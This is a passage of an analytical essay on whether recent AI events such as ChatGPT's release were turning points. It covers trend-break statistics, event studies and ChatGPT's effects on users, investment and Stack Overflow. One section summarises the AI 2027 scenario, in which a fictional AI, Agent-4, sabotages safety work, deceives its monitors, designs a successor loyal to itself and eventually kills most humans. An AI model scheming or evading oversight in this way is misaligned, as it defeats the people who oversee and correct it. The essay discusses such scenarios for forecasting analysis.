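# Whether recent AI events were turning points: ChatGPT, the OpenAI board crisis and DeepSeek R1

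## What counts as a turning point, and which ones AI scenarios expect

Three recent AI events have a reputation as turning points, and commentators called each one decisive at the time. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try for free. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and five days later he was set to return. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones on some tasks, and a week later the shares of American chip-makers fell sharply. It is hard to tell whether the commentators were right, because AI was already attracting large amounts of money, talent and computing power before all three events.

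A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text, using something like the whole internet, and then train to follow instructions. A frontier laboratory is a company that builds the most capable models of its day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. R1 was an open-weight model, meaning that DeepSeek published its trained parameters. Anyone could download, run and adapt it, and nobody could recall the copies.

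Many people who write about the future of AI build their stories around a single turning point. The record of past events that looked like turning points is some evidence, though far from conclusive, about how to read those stories.

### Why nobody can recognise a turning point on the day

A turning point is an event that gives a development a lasting new direction it would not otherwise have taken. An event can be large without being a turning point. *Turning points* (2008), an essay on the philosophy of social science, gives the example of Nguyen van Thieu, who took office in South Vietnam in 1967 amid talk of a new era, but the old policies and the slide towards defeat continued. The essay offers the New Deal as a more promising candidate because it set American political life on a course that later events followed.

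The sociologist Andrew Abbott gave a formal account of turning points in *On the Concept of Turning Point* (1997). Legewie and Tucci set out his position in *Conceptualizing Turning Points in Socio-economic Trajectories* (2019), a review of how researchers study turning points in people's lives. For Abbott, a turning point redirects a process that already had a direction, and an observer can identify it only in hindsight, once enough time has passed to see whether a new path has begun. In the simplest version, the turning point is a maximum or minimum of a mathematical function. For example, if a company's revenue climbs for ten years and then falls for ten, the peak is the turning point. On the day of the peak, however, revenue is merely at a record high, as it was on most days of the climb, and only the later decline makes that day the peak. In *Time Matters*, a 2001 essay collection, Abbott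 returned to why people always miss turning points while they are happening.

Legewie and Tucci raise two objections to the formal version that apply well to AI. An apparent peak may be part of a cycle, in which case the change will reverse as the cycle continues. And some profound changes produce no peak or trough. The second objection is serious for AI because most of the measures people care about (users, investment, the abilities of models) have risen more or less continuously for years, so a search for maxima would find nothing. The useful comparison is between the measure after the event and its earlier trend extended forward.

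Suppose a measure grew by *a* units a month before the event. There are at least three things it might do next:

- It grows faster, by *b* units a month. After *t* months the gap between the measure and its prior trend is (*b* − *a*) × *t*, and the gap keeps widening.
- It jumps once, by *c* units, and then grows at the old rate. The gap stays at *c*. The measure is now *c*/*a* months ahead of schedule, and nothing else about its path has changed.
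- It jumps by *c* units and then sinks back, so that the gap shrinks to zero.

Only the faster growth is clearly a new direction. The single jump is a head start, and the spike that fades is an episode. In the first weeks, however, all of them look like a number somewhat higher than people expected, and no cleverness on the observer's part can separate them without later data. (Statistical tests can say how big a gap must be before chance stops being a good explanation, but they need the later data too.)

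One research tradition identifies turning points by asking people which events changed their own lives. Legewie and Tucci cite a study of military service in which Elder, Gimbel and Ivie (1991) asked respondents to list five turning points in their lives; education, marriage and war came up often. But the standard varies from one respondent to the next, and an outsider may find some of the listed changes minor. A headline that calls a product launch historic is roughly this kind of evidence, and it's good evidence about how the launch felt. That feeling can also affect the outcome, since an investor or minister who believes that everything has changed may act on the belief. In that case, the launch should be judged by the action and whether it would have happened anyway.

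### Five questions for every case

The definition is too condensed to apply directly to an event as messy as a product launch or a boardroom fight, so it helps to split it into five questions.

1. Did a measure leave its prior trend? "Investment rose after the release" says very little if investment was already rising.
2. Did the change fall within a short time? Weeks or months suggest a link to the event. Over several years, so many other things change that the link becomes hard to defend.
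3. Did it run through few people or organisations? A board of directors can decide something. Millions of customers can't, at least not in the same sense.
4. Would it have come soon anyway? This asks for the counterfactual, what would have happened without the event, which nobody can observe. There is often indirect evidence, though, such as a rival's nearly finished product or a law already in draft.
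5. Did it last?

Concentrated consequences arrive quickly and pass through a few decisions or organisations, while diffuse ones spread over years and many actors, none of whom settles the outcome. Neither kind is generally more important. A struggle inside one company might involve a dozen people over a weekend without changing the company's course, while a technology might remake an economy with no single date marking the change. Because a case can score high on drama and low on everything else, it's worth keeping the answers separate instead of adding them up.

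Judging what would have come anyway also requires distinguishing triggers from causes. A trigger sets the date of a change, while a cause, in the strict sense used here, is something without which the change would not have come. Suppose a newspaper publishes a damaging letter and a minister resigns that afternoon. If two other newspapers had the letter and planned to print it the same week, publication was a trigger, because the minister would have resigned that week anyway. If the newspaper held the only copy, publication was a cause. The public sees the same sequence of events in both cases, so people can easily mistake a trigger for a cause.

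What counts as "soon" depends on how fast everything else is moving. An event that brings a data-protection law forward by three months has probably changed little except the date. If two companies are racing to build the same weapon, three months could decide the outcome. Scenario writers who expect very fast progress in AI are in effect claiming that AI development will become more like the weapons race than the law, and that small differences in timing will then have large and permanent effects.

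### The vote in *AI 2027*

The best-known scenario of this type is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues published it in April 2025 as their best guess at what the arrival of superhuman AI might look like. Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people have read it, including US Vice President JD Vance.

Much of AI 2027 is about trends. It says its forecast through 2026 relies heavily on extending straight lines for computing power, algorithmic progress and test scores. A fictional company called OpenBrain leads the other companies by three to nine months and uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. By September 2027, it is running 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4 and making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. The leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is two months behind.

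Then OpenBrain's safety researchers begin to suspect, on indirect evidence, that Agent-4 is working against them. Adding random noise to copies of the system improves its work on some safety tasks, as if it had been spending effort on sabotage, and tools that monitor its internal states keep raising alarms about deception and takeover. Each finding has an innocent explanation. The researchers write a memo, and in October 2027 a whistleblower leaks it to the *New York Times*.

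A public backlash follows. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House expands its contract with OpenBrain and creates an Oversight Committee that includes both government employees and company leaders. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea after employees protest. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give away America's lead.

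*AI 2027* splits into two endings at a committee vote, which scenario writers call a branch point. The committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the other. Everything before the vote is the same, and two of the ten members vote differently.

If the vote is to continue, OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs go away without removing the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 wins the government's trust. According to the scenario, December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. In mid-2030 the AI systems kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. If the vote is to slow down, OpenBrain cuts the link that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate, brings in outside researchers, catches the copies in contradictory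 lies and shuts the system down. It then builds successors whose reasoning people can read. Humans survive, but a small committee ends up with alarming power.

In this story, the leak looks like a trigger. The public was already suspicious of AI, and the White House was nervous about the pace of progress and the power of a single private company before the memo appeared. Some form of government control seems likely even if the whistleblower stays quiet, though perhaps not in October, and a few months' delay might have been fatal. The vote is a cause in the strict sense. We can tell because the scenario includes both versions of events, whereas historians of ChatGPT have only one to study.

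On most of the five questions, the vote is a very clear turning point. Its effects come within months, ten people make the decision, and human extinction is permanent. The counterfactual is less clear. If OpenBrain stops and DeepCent reaches the same point two months later, the vote has only moved the danger to another country, as opponents of a slowdown argue in the story. The slowdown ending deals with this problem through further decisions. For example, the President forces the trailing American companies to hand over most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The safer systems also have to get good enough in time. So the vote is necessary for the good ending but far from sufficient.

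The race ending of AI 2027 came first, because it seemed most plausible to the writers. They then added the slowdown ending, which starts from the same branching point, to depict a more hopeful outcome. AI 2027 presents its scenario as one of many possible futures, informed by about 25 tabletop exercises, and says that its writers explored many other branches. The 6–4 vote therefore shouldn't be read as a forecast that a committee will one day decide the matter by a margin of two. These caveats still leave a strong, more general claim that at some point soon, a handful of people could face a choice with enormous and irreversible consequences.

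### Other scenarios with two endings

More than one group uses the two-ending format. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, presents five scenarios, each with two endings. It derives them from several factors, starting with two: whether automated research makes AI improve quickly or progress levels off, and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones control the most advanced systems.

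In the scenario "Plateau", the turning point is a training run. By late 2026 progress has slowed because the companies have used up the good training data and investors have lost confidence. A company called FrontierAI takes a final risk on a training run with five times the computing power of any earlier public model. In one ending, the run yields modest gains, the chief executive speculates in an interview about a new "AI winter", and AI stocks collapse. In the other, the run succeeds. Four months later a competitor that publishes its model weights matches the result, outsiders remove the safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

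This branch point differs from a committee vote because FrontierAI's leaders choose to start the run but can't choose how it turns out. If bigger models have stopped getting much better, that was already true before the run, which only reveals it. The interview determines when the crash happens, but the technical ceiling causes it. Even if the run goes well, FrontierAI probably isn't the only company that could have achieved the result, since a rival catches up within four months.

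Kokotajlo's group has since changed some of the assumptions that made one committee so powerful. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026, whereas the earlier scenario had one dominant firm. It therefore gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only a month behind. This matters for identifying turning points because the closer the rivals are, the less one company's decision to stop can achieve by itself.

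In the group's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the decisive choice shifts to national governments. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China strike a verified deal to ban runaway growth in AI capabilities, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of safety work. Co-author Thomas Larsen spoke in Axios' *First look* (2026) of spreading the development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The deal is still a big event, but its effects depend on governments and companies in several countries sticking to it year after year.

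## How to test whether an event changed a trend

Testing whether a measure left its prior trend is partly a statistical problem, which economists and epidemiologists have worked on for decades. Four methods are especially useful for recent AI events. An event study compares one company's share price with the rest of the stock market. An interrupted time series compares a measure with its own past. A break test searches a series for the dates at which it changed. Difference-in-differences compares the people or firms that an event reached with those it didn't. The arithmetic is fairly easy in all four, and most disagreements are about which comparison to make.

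### Event studies

A share that falls on the day of big news might have fallen anyway, because the whole market had a bad day. An event study takes out the market's part. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, describes the usual procedure:

1. Choose the event window, meaning the days on which to look for a reaction. It often includes the day after the announcement, since some news comes out after the exchange has closed.
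2. Choose an estimation window before the event. MacKinlay uses 250 trading days in his own example.
3. Within the estimation window, fit a straight line that relates the share's daily return (its percentage change in price) to the market's. The line has two parameters. α is the return to expect from the share on a day when the market stands still, and β is how many per cent the share tends to move when the market moves by one per cent.
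4. Subtract the return that the line predicts from the actual return.

In symbols:

abnormal return = *R*ᵢ − (α + β*R*ₘ)

*R*ᵢ is the share's return in the event window, and *R*ₘ is the return of a broad index such as the S&P 500. Suppose a share with a β of 1.5 and an α close to zero falls 10% on a day when the market falls 2%. The line predicts a fall of 3%, so the abnormal return is −7%.

Whether an abnormal return of −7% is unusual depends on how much the share's abnormal returns usually vary. If their standard deviation on ordinary days is 2%, chance will hardly ever produce such a fall, but if it is 5%, the fall is unremarkable. When the news is big enough to move the whole market, part of the market's 2% fall may itself be an effect of the event, and the subtraction removes that part from the estimate.

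The method works best on many similar events. MacKinlay's example covers 600 earnings announcements by 30 large American companies. On the day of good news, their shares rose an average of 0.97% more than the market model predicted, with a standard error of 0.10%. He warns that a test on one event is unlikely to be useful, and ChatGPT's release, the OpenAI board crisis and R1's release are one event each. Testing twenty chip-makers instead of one helps less than it seems to, because shares in the same industry tend to fall together.

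### Interrupted time series

Most things people want to know about, such as user numbers, job adverts and spending, have no share price. For these, a researcher can fit the trend before the event, extend it forward and measure how far the later data depart from it. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, demonstrate this with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began in January 2005. They used 59 months of hospital admissions for acute coronary events, such as heart attacks, and found that admissions fell by about 11% after the ban.

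The standard equation is:

*Y*ₜ = *a* + *bt* + *cD*ₜ + *d*(*t* − *T*)*D*ₜ + *e*ₜ

The letters start afresh here:

- *Y*ₜ is the measure in month *t*, counted from the start of the series.
- *a* is the starting level, and *b* is the growth per month before the event.
- *T* is the month of the event. *D*ₜ is a switch that equals 0 before *T* and 1 from then on, so the terms that contain it only matter after the event.
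- *c* is the jump at the event, and *d* is the change in the monthly slope.
- *e*ₜ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained in that month.

The counterfactual is the old trend continued, *a* + *bt*. The estimated effect in any month after the event is *c* + *d*(*t* − *T*), the fitted value minus the counterfactual.

Suppose a series stands at 100 when the event happens and at 118 six months later. Before the event it grew by 2 a month, so the prior trend predicts 112 and the effect seems to be 6. Either a single jump of 6 or a rise in monthly growth from 2 to 3 would produce this result, and an analyst needs data from the months in between to distinguish them.

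If the slope had already risen to 3 eight months before the event, the right prediction would be 100 + 6 × 3 = 118, and the effect would disappear even though the data after the event are the same. An analyst who missed the earlier change and averaged growth over the two years before the event would get about 2.3 a month, a prediction of 114 and a false effect of 4.

This problem arises with AI. Cao, Hua and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?* that an index of American job adverts had a break around June 2022, months before ChatGPT, probably because of rising interest rates and cuts in technology hiring.

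Neighbouring months also tend to resemble each other, which statisticians call autocorrelation. Sixty months of data can hold much less information than sixty independent observations, and ordinary drift can look like an effect if the test doesn't account for this. Lopez Bernal and his co-authors recommend always checking for autocorrelation and seasonal patterns. For example, a chatbot popular with students will probably lose users every summer.

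### Searching for the date

A researcher can guard against an earlier change by looking for one. Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, developed the theory for series that may break several times at unknown dates. The researcher estimates the dates by fitting the model to the data instead of choosing them in advance.

Take 60 months of data, and assume for the moment that there are exactly two breaks. The researcher sets a minimum length for a segment, say nine months, so that no line rests on a handful of points. For every permitted pair of dates, the computer fits a separate line to each of the three segments and adds up the squared errors:

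*S* = Σ(*Y*ₜ − *a*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ*t*)²

Here *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ are the level and slope of the line in segment *j*, and the sum runs over all 60 months. The estimated break dates are the pair with the smallest *S*. The search takes little computation because a series of 60 months contains at most 60 × 61 / 2 = 1,830 different segments, so the computer can fit each one once and then look for the best combination.

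An extra break never makes the best fit worse, so the researcher needs a rule for when to stop adding them. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, recommend first testing whether there are any breaks, up to a maximum number. They think a maximum of five is usually enough. If there is at least one break, the researcher tests for additional breaks one at a time until another no longer improves the fit by more than chance would. The improvement must be larger than in a test of one date fixed in advance, because the best of, say, fifty candidate dates will seem to improve the fit by luck alone.

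A break test can easily date a large change in a trend, but its date for a small one can be imprecise. Casini and Perron report that one common way of calculating the margin of error makes it too narrow for small breaks, while a more reliable way sometimes gives a range as long as the whole series. A break dated to November 2022 may therefore have happened at any point in 2022 or 2023.

These tests also can't detect breaks near the ends of a series. If each segment must last at least nine months, the test can't place a break in the first or last nine months, which rules out the recent events people most want to judge. A test for a single break also has trouble detecting a spike that fades, because the series returns to its earlier level.

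### Comparing exposed and unexposed groups

All of this leaves open the possibility that something else happened at the same time. Difference-in-differences deals with that by adding a group that the event didn't reach:

effect = (*E*₁ − *E*₀) − (*U*₁ − *U*₀)

*E*₀ and *E*₁ are the exposed group's averages before and after the event, and *U*₀ and *U*₁ are the unexposed group's. For example, a chatbot might be available in one country and blocked in its neighbour. Suppose visits to homework-help websites fall from 100 to 70 in the first country and from 100 to 85 in the second. The second country's visits fell by 15 without the chatbot, so the chatbot's effect in the first is −30 − (−15) = −15.

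The calculation assumes that, without the event, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together before the event. Similar earlier trends support the assumption but don't prove it, because two groups can move together for years and then react differently to the same recession. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) proposes a sensitivity analysis for cases where the usual check isn't enough.

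For AI, the harder problem is often finding a group that wasn't exposed. ChatGPT became available in much of the world at once, so researchers tend to compare occupations or firms that AI affects more with those it affects less. This comparison misses any effect common to both groups. Effects can also spill over into the less affected group. If a study compares translators with teachers, for example, translators who lose work and retrain as teachers change the job market for teachers too.

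### How the tests go wrong

The most tempting error, which threatens several of these methods, is to choose a date because it is famous. Hansen (1992), writing about tests for unstable models, gives the example of the 1974 oil shock. Economists believe the shock slowed growth because they saw growth slow afterwards. A test at 1974 therefore uses a date they picked after looking at the data, so the usual thresholds for significance no longer apply. The same problem affects tests at November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. A useful check is to run the same test at other dates. If March or August 2022 shows an equally strong effect, the test gives no particular reason to attribute the change to ChatGPT's release.

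A confounder is something else that changed at about the same time and could have produced the same effect. A long trend accounts for influences that change slowly, such as the age of a population, but not for sudden ones, such as a jump in interest rates. In the Italian study, hospitals had been introducing a new blood test for heart damage since 2000, which could have changed how many coronary events they recorded. Researchers can add a confounder to the regression if they have measured it. If they haven't, or don't know about it, a good comparison group is the best protection.

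Anticipation makes effects look too small. Suppose a new law would make a company worth $90 a share instead of $100, and investors are 80% sure that it will pass. The share trades at about $92 the day before the vote and falls by only $2 when the law passes, although the full effect is $10. The price moves by (1 − *p*) times the full effect, where *p* is the probability that investors had assigned to the event. Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2011) list this prior probability among the main sources of bias in event studies, and suggest using prediction markets to estimate it. Even ordinary earnings news affects prices before it is announced. In MacKinlay's sample, the shares of companies with good news gained about 1% relative to the market over the twenty days before the announcement, roughly as much as on the day itself.

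The opposite problem is a delayed reaction. A smoking ban can reduce heart attacks within weeks, but lung cancer takes far longer to respond. For an outcome that slow, Lopez Bernal and his colleagues suggest studying smoking rates instead. Spending on data centres probably responds slowly too, since years can pass between a decision and a finished building. But a researcher who allows a delay of any length can credit the event with almost any later change. Researchers should decide what delay to expect, and whether to look for a jump or a new slope, before they look at the results.

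*Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (Ekkayokkaya et al., 2023) advises making event windows as short as possible. Shorter windows make effects easier to detect. MacKinlay calculates that with 50 shares and a true effect of 1%, a test detects the effect 94% of the time with daily data but only 12% of the time with monthly data. Long windows also let in other news. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) uses windows of 15 trading days either side of 47 model releases to allow for leaks, and many of them overlap. A two-day window avoids most of these problems, but it can't show whether an effect lasted, which is part of what makes an event a turning point.

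A researcher who tests enough outcomes will find one that appears to have changed, even if the event had no effect. If the event affected none of 20 independent outcomes, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The same problem can arise across a field if twenty teams test one outcome each and only those with significant results publish.

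### Prices are about expectations

An event study of a share price, even a perfect one, measures only a change in what investors expect. A share is worth roughly what buyers think the company's future profits are worth today, so its price can fall by a sixth in a day while the company's factories, orders and staff stay unchanged. If investors decide that a cheaper AI model will halve the demand for chips, chip shares will fall at once. Demand may then halve, stay the same or double, and researchers need sales figures from the following years to find out which.

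A later recovery in the price doesn't prove that the first reaction was foolish, because investors may have learned something new in the meantime. Prices provide quick evidence of what people with money at stake believe.

### Never and a year later are different counterfactuals

Extending the old trend forward estimates what would have happened without the event. For AI, the more realistic alternative is often that something similar would have happened later, perhaps at another company. Comparing what actually happened with each of these alternatives can give very different answers.

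In the earlier example, the series stood at 100. If the event raised its slope from 2 a month to 3, the series would reach 172 after two years, compared with 148 without the event, so the effect would be 24. If the same event had come a year later, the series would have grown by 2 a month for the first year and 3 a month for the second, reaching 160. That is 12 lower, so half of the measured effect comes from the event's timing. The timing would make no lasting difference if the event had instead caused a single jump of 6, because the series would stand at 154 after two years whether the event came on time or a year late.

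Only one history took place, so no regression on its data can show whether a rival would have released a similar product in three months or in three years, or whether the delayed version would have had the same effect. Comparing places that got a technology at different times helps a little, but even where a chatbot arrives late, it already exists elsewhere and its makers' competitors have already reacted to it. Estimating the delay requires indirect evidence from outside the series, such as a rival's internal plans.

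## ChatGPT: users, investment and model development

OpenAI and several rivals had built most of the parts before ChatGPT's release, so there is quite a lot of indirect evidence about how long a substitute would have taken to appear.

### What was new on 30 November 2022

OpenAI (2022) presented ChatGPT as a free "research preview" and asked the public for feedback. The company made the chatbot by fine-tuning a model from its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Human trainers first wrote conversations for the model to imitate, playing both the user and the assistant. They then ranked alternative answers to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the chatbot over several rounds to raise the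 scores the reward model gave its answers.

OpenAI had already used these methods for InstructGPT, a model built to follow written instructions, which its customers had been using since January 2022. It released text-davinci-003, another GPT-3.5 model, two days before ChatGPT (Dong, Stratopoulos and Wang, 2024, *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance*). VentureBeat covered both releases in one article, *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*. ChatGPT added a free web page and a model that could hold a conversation.

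### Whether a similar product was months away

OpenAI had already trained a better model when it released ChatGPT. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to its system card, a document about the model's risks. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. Even without the GPT-3.5 chatbot, OpenAI would presumably have released GPT-4 to the public during 2023, quite possibly on a chat page.

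Rivals also had chatbots but were holding them back from general release. Google had shown one called LaMDA in 2021 and let small groups try a restricted version in 2022. Anthropic had an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022. That September, DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, described a chatbot called Sparrow. *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*, an online overview, quotes DeepMind's caveat that Sparrow's rules "require substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage".

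Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023, and Anthropic opened access to Claude in March, but by then both companies were reacting to ChatGPT. Without it they might have waited much longer, so these dates don't show when an alternative would have appeared. What the companies had built before November 2022 is better evidence, and it suggests that caution was holding them back more than missing technology.

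Some evidence also suggests that another chatbot would not have quickly taken ChatGPT's place. Meta opened a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022, but it never attracted a mass audience. In November, Meta took down its demo of Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days of criticism. Another bad reception might have made every company more cautious. A free chatbot at least as good as ChatGPT would probably still have appeared by the end of 2023, most likely from OpenAI. If so, ChatGPT's release brought mass use forward by a few months to a year.

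ChatGPT's release date probably mattered even less for the next models. GPT-4 was already finished when ChatGPT came out. Meta released its LLaMA models in February 2023 and Google released PaLM 2 in May, and companies usually need many months to plan, train and test models of that size. Any effect of ChatGPT on model-building should therefore appear mainly in models from late 2023 onwards. Capabilities improved faster from 2024, but new training methods could explain some or all of that.

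### Users

*Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) repeats the best-known figures, that ChatGPT reached a million users in five days and 100 million in two months, while Instagram took two and a half years to reach 100 million. Sam Altman announced the first million in a tweet. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated the 100 million from web-traffic data, counting everyone who used ChatGPT at least once in January 2023. OpenAI's later figures count weekly users.

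| Date | Users | Period counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 100 million | month | UBS estimate |
| November 2023 | 100 million | week | OpenAI |
| August 2024 | 200 million | week | OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 400 million | week | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | 800 million | week | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | week | OpenAI |

ChatGPT's weekly users probably increased during 2023, even though both figures are 100 million, because the January figure is monthly and the later one is weekly. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in January counts towards the monthly figure but only one week's figure, so the weekly number in January was probably well below 100 million.

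According to OpenAI's figures, ChatGPT gained users fastest long after its release. It added about 11 million weekly users a month between November 2023 and August 2024, and about 50 million a month between February and October 2025. Two thirds of its weekly users in September 2026 came after February 2025, when the product was more than two years old and ran on far better models.

This series can't show whether the release was a trend break, because ChatGPT had no users before its launch and therefore no prior trend. The better measure would be total use of language models, including those that other companies had built into their products, but no good series for that starts before November 2022.

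### Investment

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and reportedly another $2 billion before ChatGPT came out. On 23 January 2023 it announced a further investment over several years, which news reports put at $10 billion. ChatGPT's release may have made this deal bigger or quicker, but it can't have started the talks, because the *Wall Street Journal* had reported in October 2022, before the release, that they were already advanced. Microsoft held a stake of about 27% after OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

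Google's reaction is a clearer case of a quick effect. In December 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red" and were reassigning teams to work on AI products. Google announced Bard less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, and in April 2023 it merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. A few executives made these decisions within five months, and Google had already had the technology behind Bard for well over a year, so the sudden hurry is hard to explain without ChatGPT.

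Total capital spending responded much later. Alphabet's was $31.5 billion in 2022 and $32.3 billion in 2023, then $52.5 billion in 2024 and about $91 billion in 2025. Meta's fell from $32 billion to $28 billion in the year after ChatGPT's release, then also began to rise. A statistical test for a break at November 2022 would show little evidence of one in either series.

However, totals can stay flat even when companies change what they buy. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, sold $4.3 billion worth of data-centre products in the quarter to April 2023 and $10.3 billion in the next. This sharp rise came about half a year after ChatGPT's release, a reasonable delay for chip orders. ChatGPT is the most natural explanation for the timing, though GPT-4 had come out in between. The much larger building programme of 2024 and 2025 is harder to attribute to ChatGPT, because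 by then companies were also responding to better models, growing revenue and each other's spending.

### Business use

The US Census Bureau has asked companies about AI every two weeks since September 2023, in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. At first, 3.7% said they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. The share rose to 5.4% by February 2024 and about 9% by mid-2025, an average of roughly a quarter of a percentage point a month, with no sudden jump.

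In November 2025 the Bureau changed the question to cover AI in any business function, such as marketing or accounting. The share soon stood at about 18%, nearly double the last results under the old wording. Most of this jump must come from the new question, so joining the two series creates a trend break at the end of 2025 that is almost no evidence of a change in what companies were doing.

The survey's data on AI use begin ten months after ChatGPT's release, so they can't rule out an early jump. But use was below 4% in September 2023, so any early jump was small.

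### The share prices of exposed companies

Investors can react to a technology within days, even if companies will take years to adopt it. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in the first version of their study, looked for such a reaction in American share prices. They used GPT-3.5 to assess 19,265 tasks from an occupational database. A task counted as exposed if ChatGPT, or tools built on it, could at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse. They averaged the scores by occupation and used online career profiles to estimate how exposed each listed company's workforce was.

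The researchers sorted the companies into five groups by exposure and compared the top fifth with the bottom fifth. In the 2024 version, Eisfeldt and colleagues report that the most exposed group earned 0.44% more a day from 30 November to 14 December 2022, or almost 5% over eleven trading days. The groups had not obviously diverged beforehand, and the gap didn't close afterwards. In the 2023 version, the gap had grown to more than 9% by the end of March. The effect held when the researchers compared companies within the same industry and when they excluded the technology sector.

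This is a better design than a test on one share, but news affecting interest rates came out in the same two weeks. On 30 November, the day of the release, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve signalled smaller rises in interest rates, and the S&P 500 gained about 3%. On 13 December, inflation figures came in lower than expected. Exposed companies tend to have fewer physical assets and high valuations, and such shares are often sensitive to interest rates. The researchers adjusted for the market's movement and several other standard factors, which should remove much of the problem, but not all of it if investors treated these shares unusually in those two weeks for reasons unrelated to AI.

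The study also based its two-week window on how much attention ChatGPT got on Twitter. That is a sensible guide to when investors noticed, but it means the window wasn't fixed in advance. The study is decent evidence that investors quickly came to expect higher profits at exposed companies.

### Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions for free, is about the best place to look for a fast effect from ChatGPT. ChatGPT could answer many of the same questions immediately, and anyone could switch to it at no cost.

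Activity on the site was already falling. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, report that weekly questions and answers fell from about 110,000 to 60,000 between 2016 and 2022, or by roughly 7,000 a year. In the six months after ChatGPT's release they fell by another 20,000, nearly six times the earlier pace. (The researchers call this more than five years' worth of decline, but at 7,000 a year it's closer to three.)

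The researchers compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two were programming sites for Russian and Chinese speakers, because OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two were for mathematics, at which the free ChatGPT was still poor. They fitted a regression version of difference-in-differences to 74 weeks of data from January 2022 to May 2023:

log(*P*ₛₜ) = *a*ₛ + *w*ₜ + *βD*ₛₜ + *e*ₛₜ

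- *P*ₛₜ is the number of posts on site *s* in week *t*.
- *a*ₛ allows for some sites being bigger than others, and *w*ₜ for anything that affects all five sites in the same week, such as Christmas.
- *D*ₛₜ equals 1 for Stack Overflow after the release and 0 otherwise.
- *β* is the effect to be estimated, and *e*ₛₜ is the unexplained remainder.

The estimate of *β* was −0.163, which means posts fell by 1 − *e*^(−0.163), or 15%, on average over the six months. Weekly estimates show a steady decline starting about eight weeks after the release. By the end of April 2023, posts were about 25% below the level expected from the comparison sites. Traffic to ChatGPT peaked at about the same time.

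The 15% estimate is imprecise. Its standard error of 0.058 implies a range from about 5% to 24%, and the estimated 10% fall in questions alone is not significant at the usual 5% level. There is stronger evidence for a fall than for its exact size. The preprint, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), used data from 2019 onwards, allowed each site its own linear trend and still found a fall of 15.6%. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) used a different method and, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report, found a drop of roughly 20% within 15 weeks.

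The most worrying alternative explanation is that the trend changed before ChatGPT's release. According to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), annual questions fell by 28% between 2020 and 2022, much faster than in the years before. *Самый главный сайт для программистов при смерти после 19 лет процветания* (2026), from the Russian technology site CNews, dates the decline to 2021 and links it to Copilot, a coding assistant that appeared that summer. But Stack Overflow moved much like the comparison sites throughout 2022, when programmers already had Copilot, so Copilot could explain the result only if its effect had suddenly grown in early 2023.

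The pattern across subjects also suggests that ChatGPT caused the decline. Posts fell most for widely used programming languages, on which the model had the most training data. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study of 9.3 million questions. After the launch, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) classified a sample of questions about Python. The share they rated advanced rose from 15% to 54% in three years, and the share they rated basic fell from about a third to 7%.

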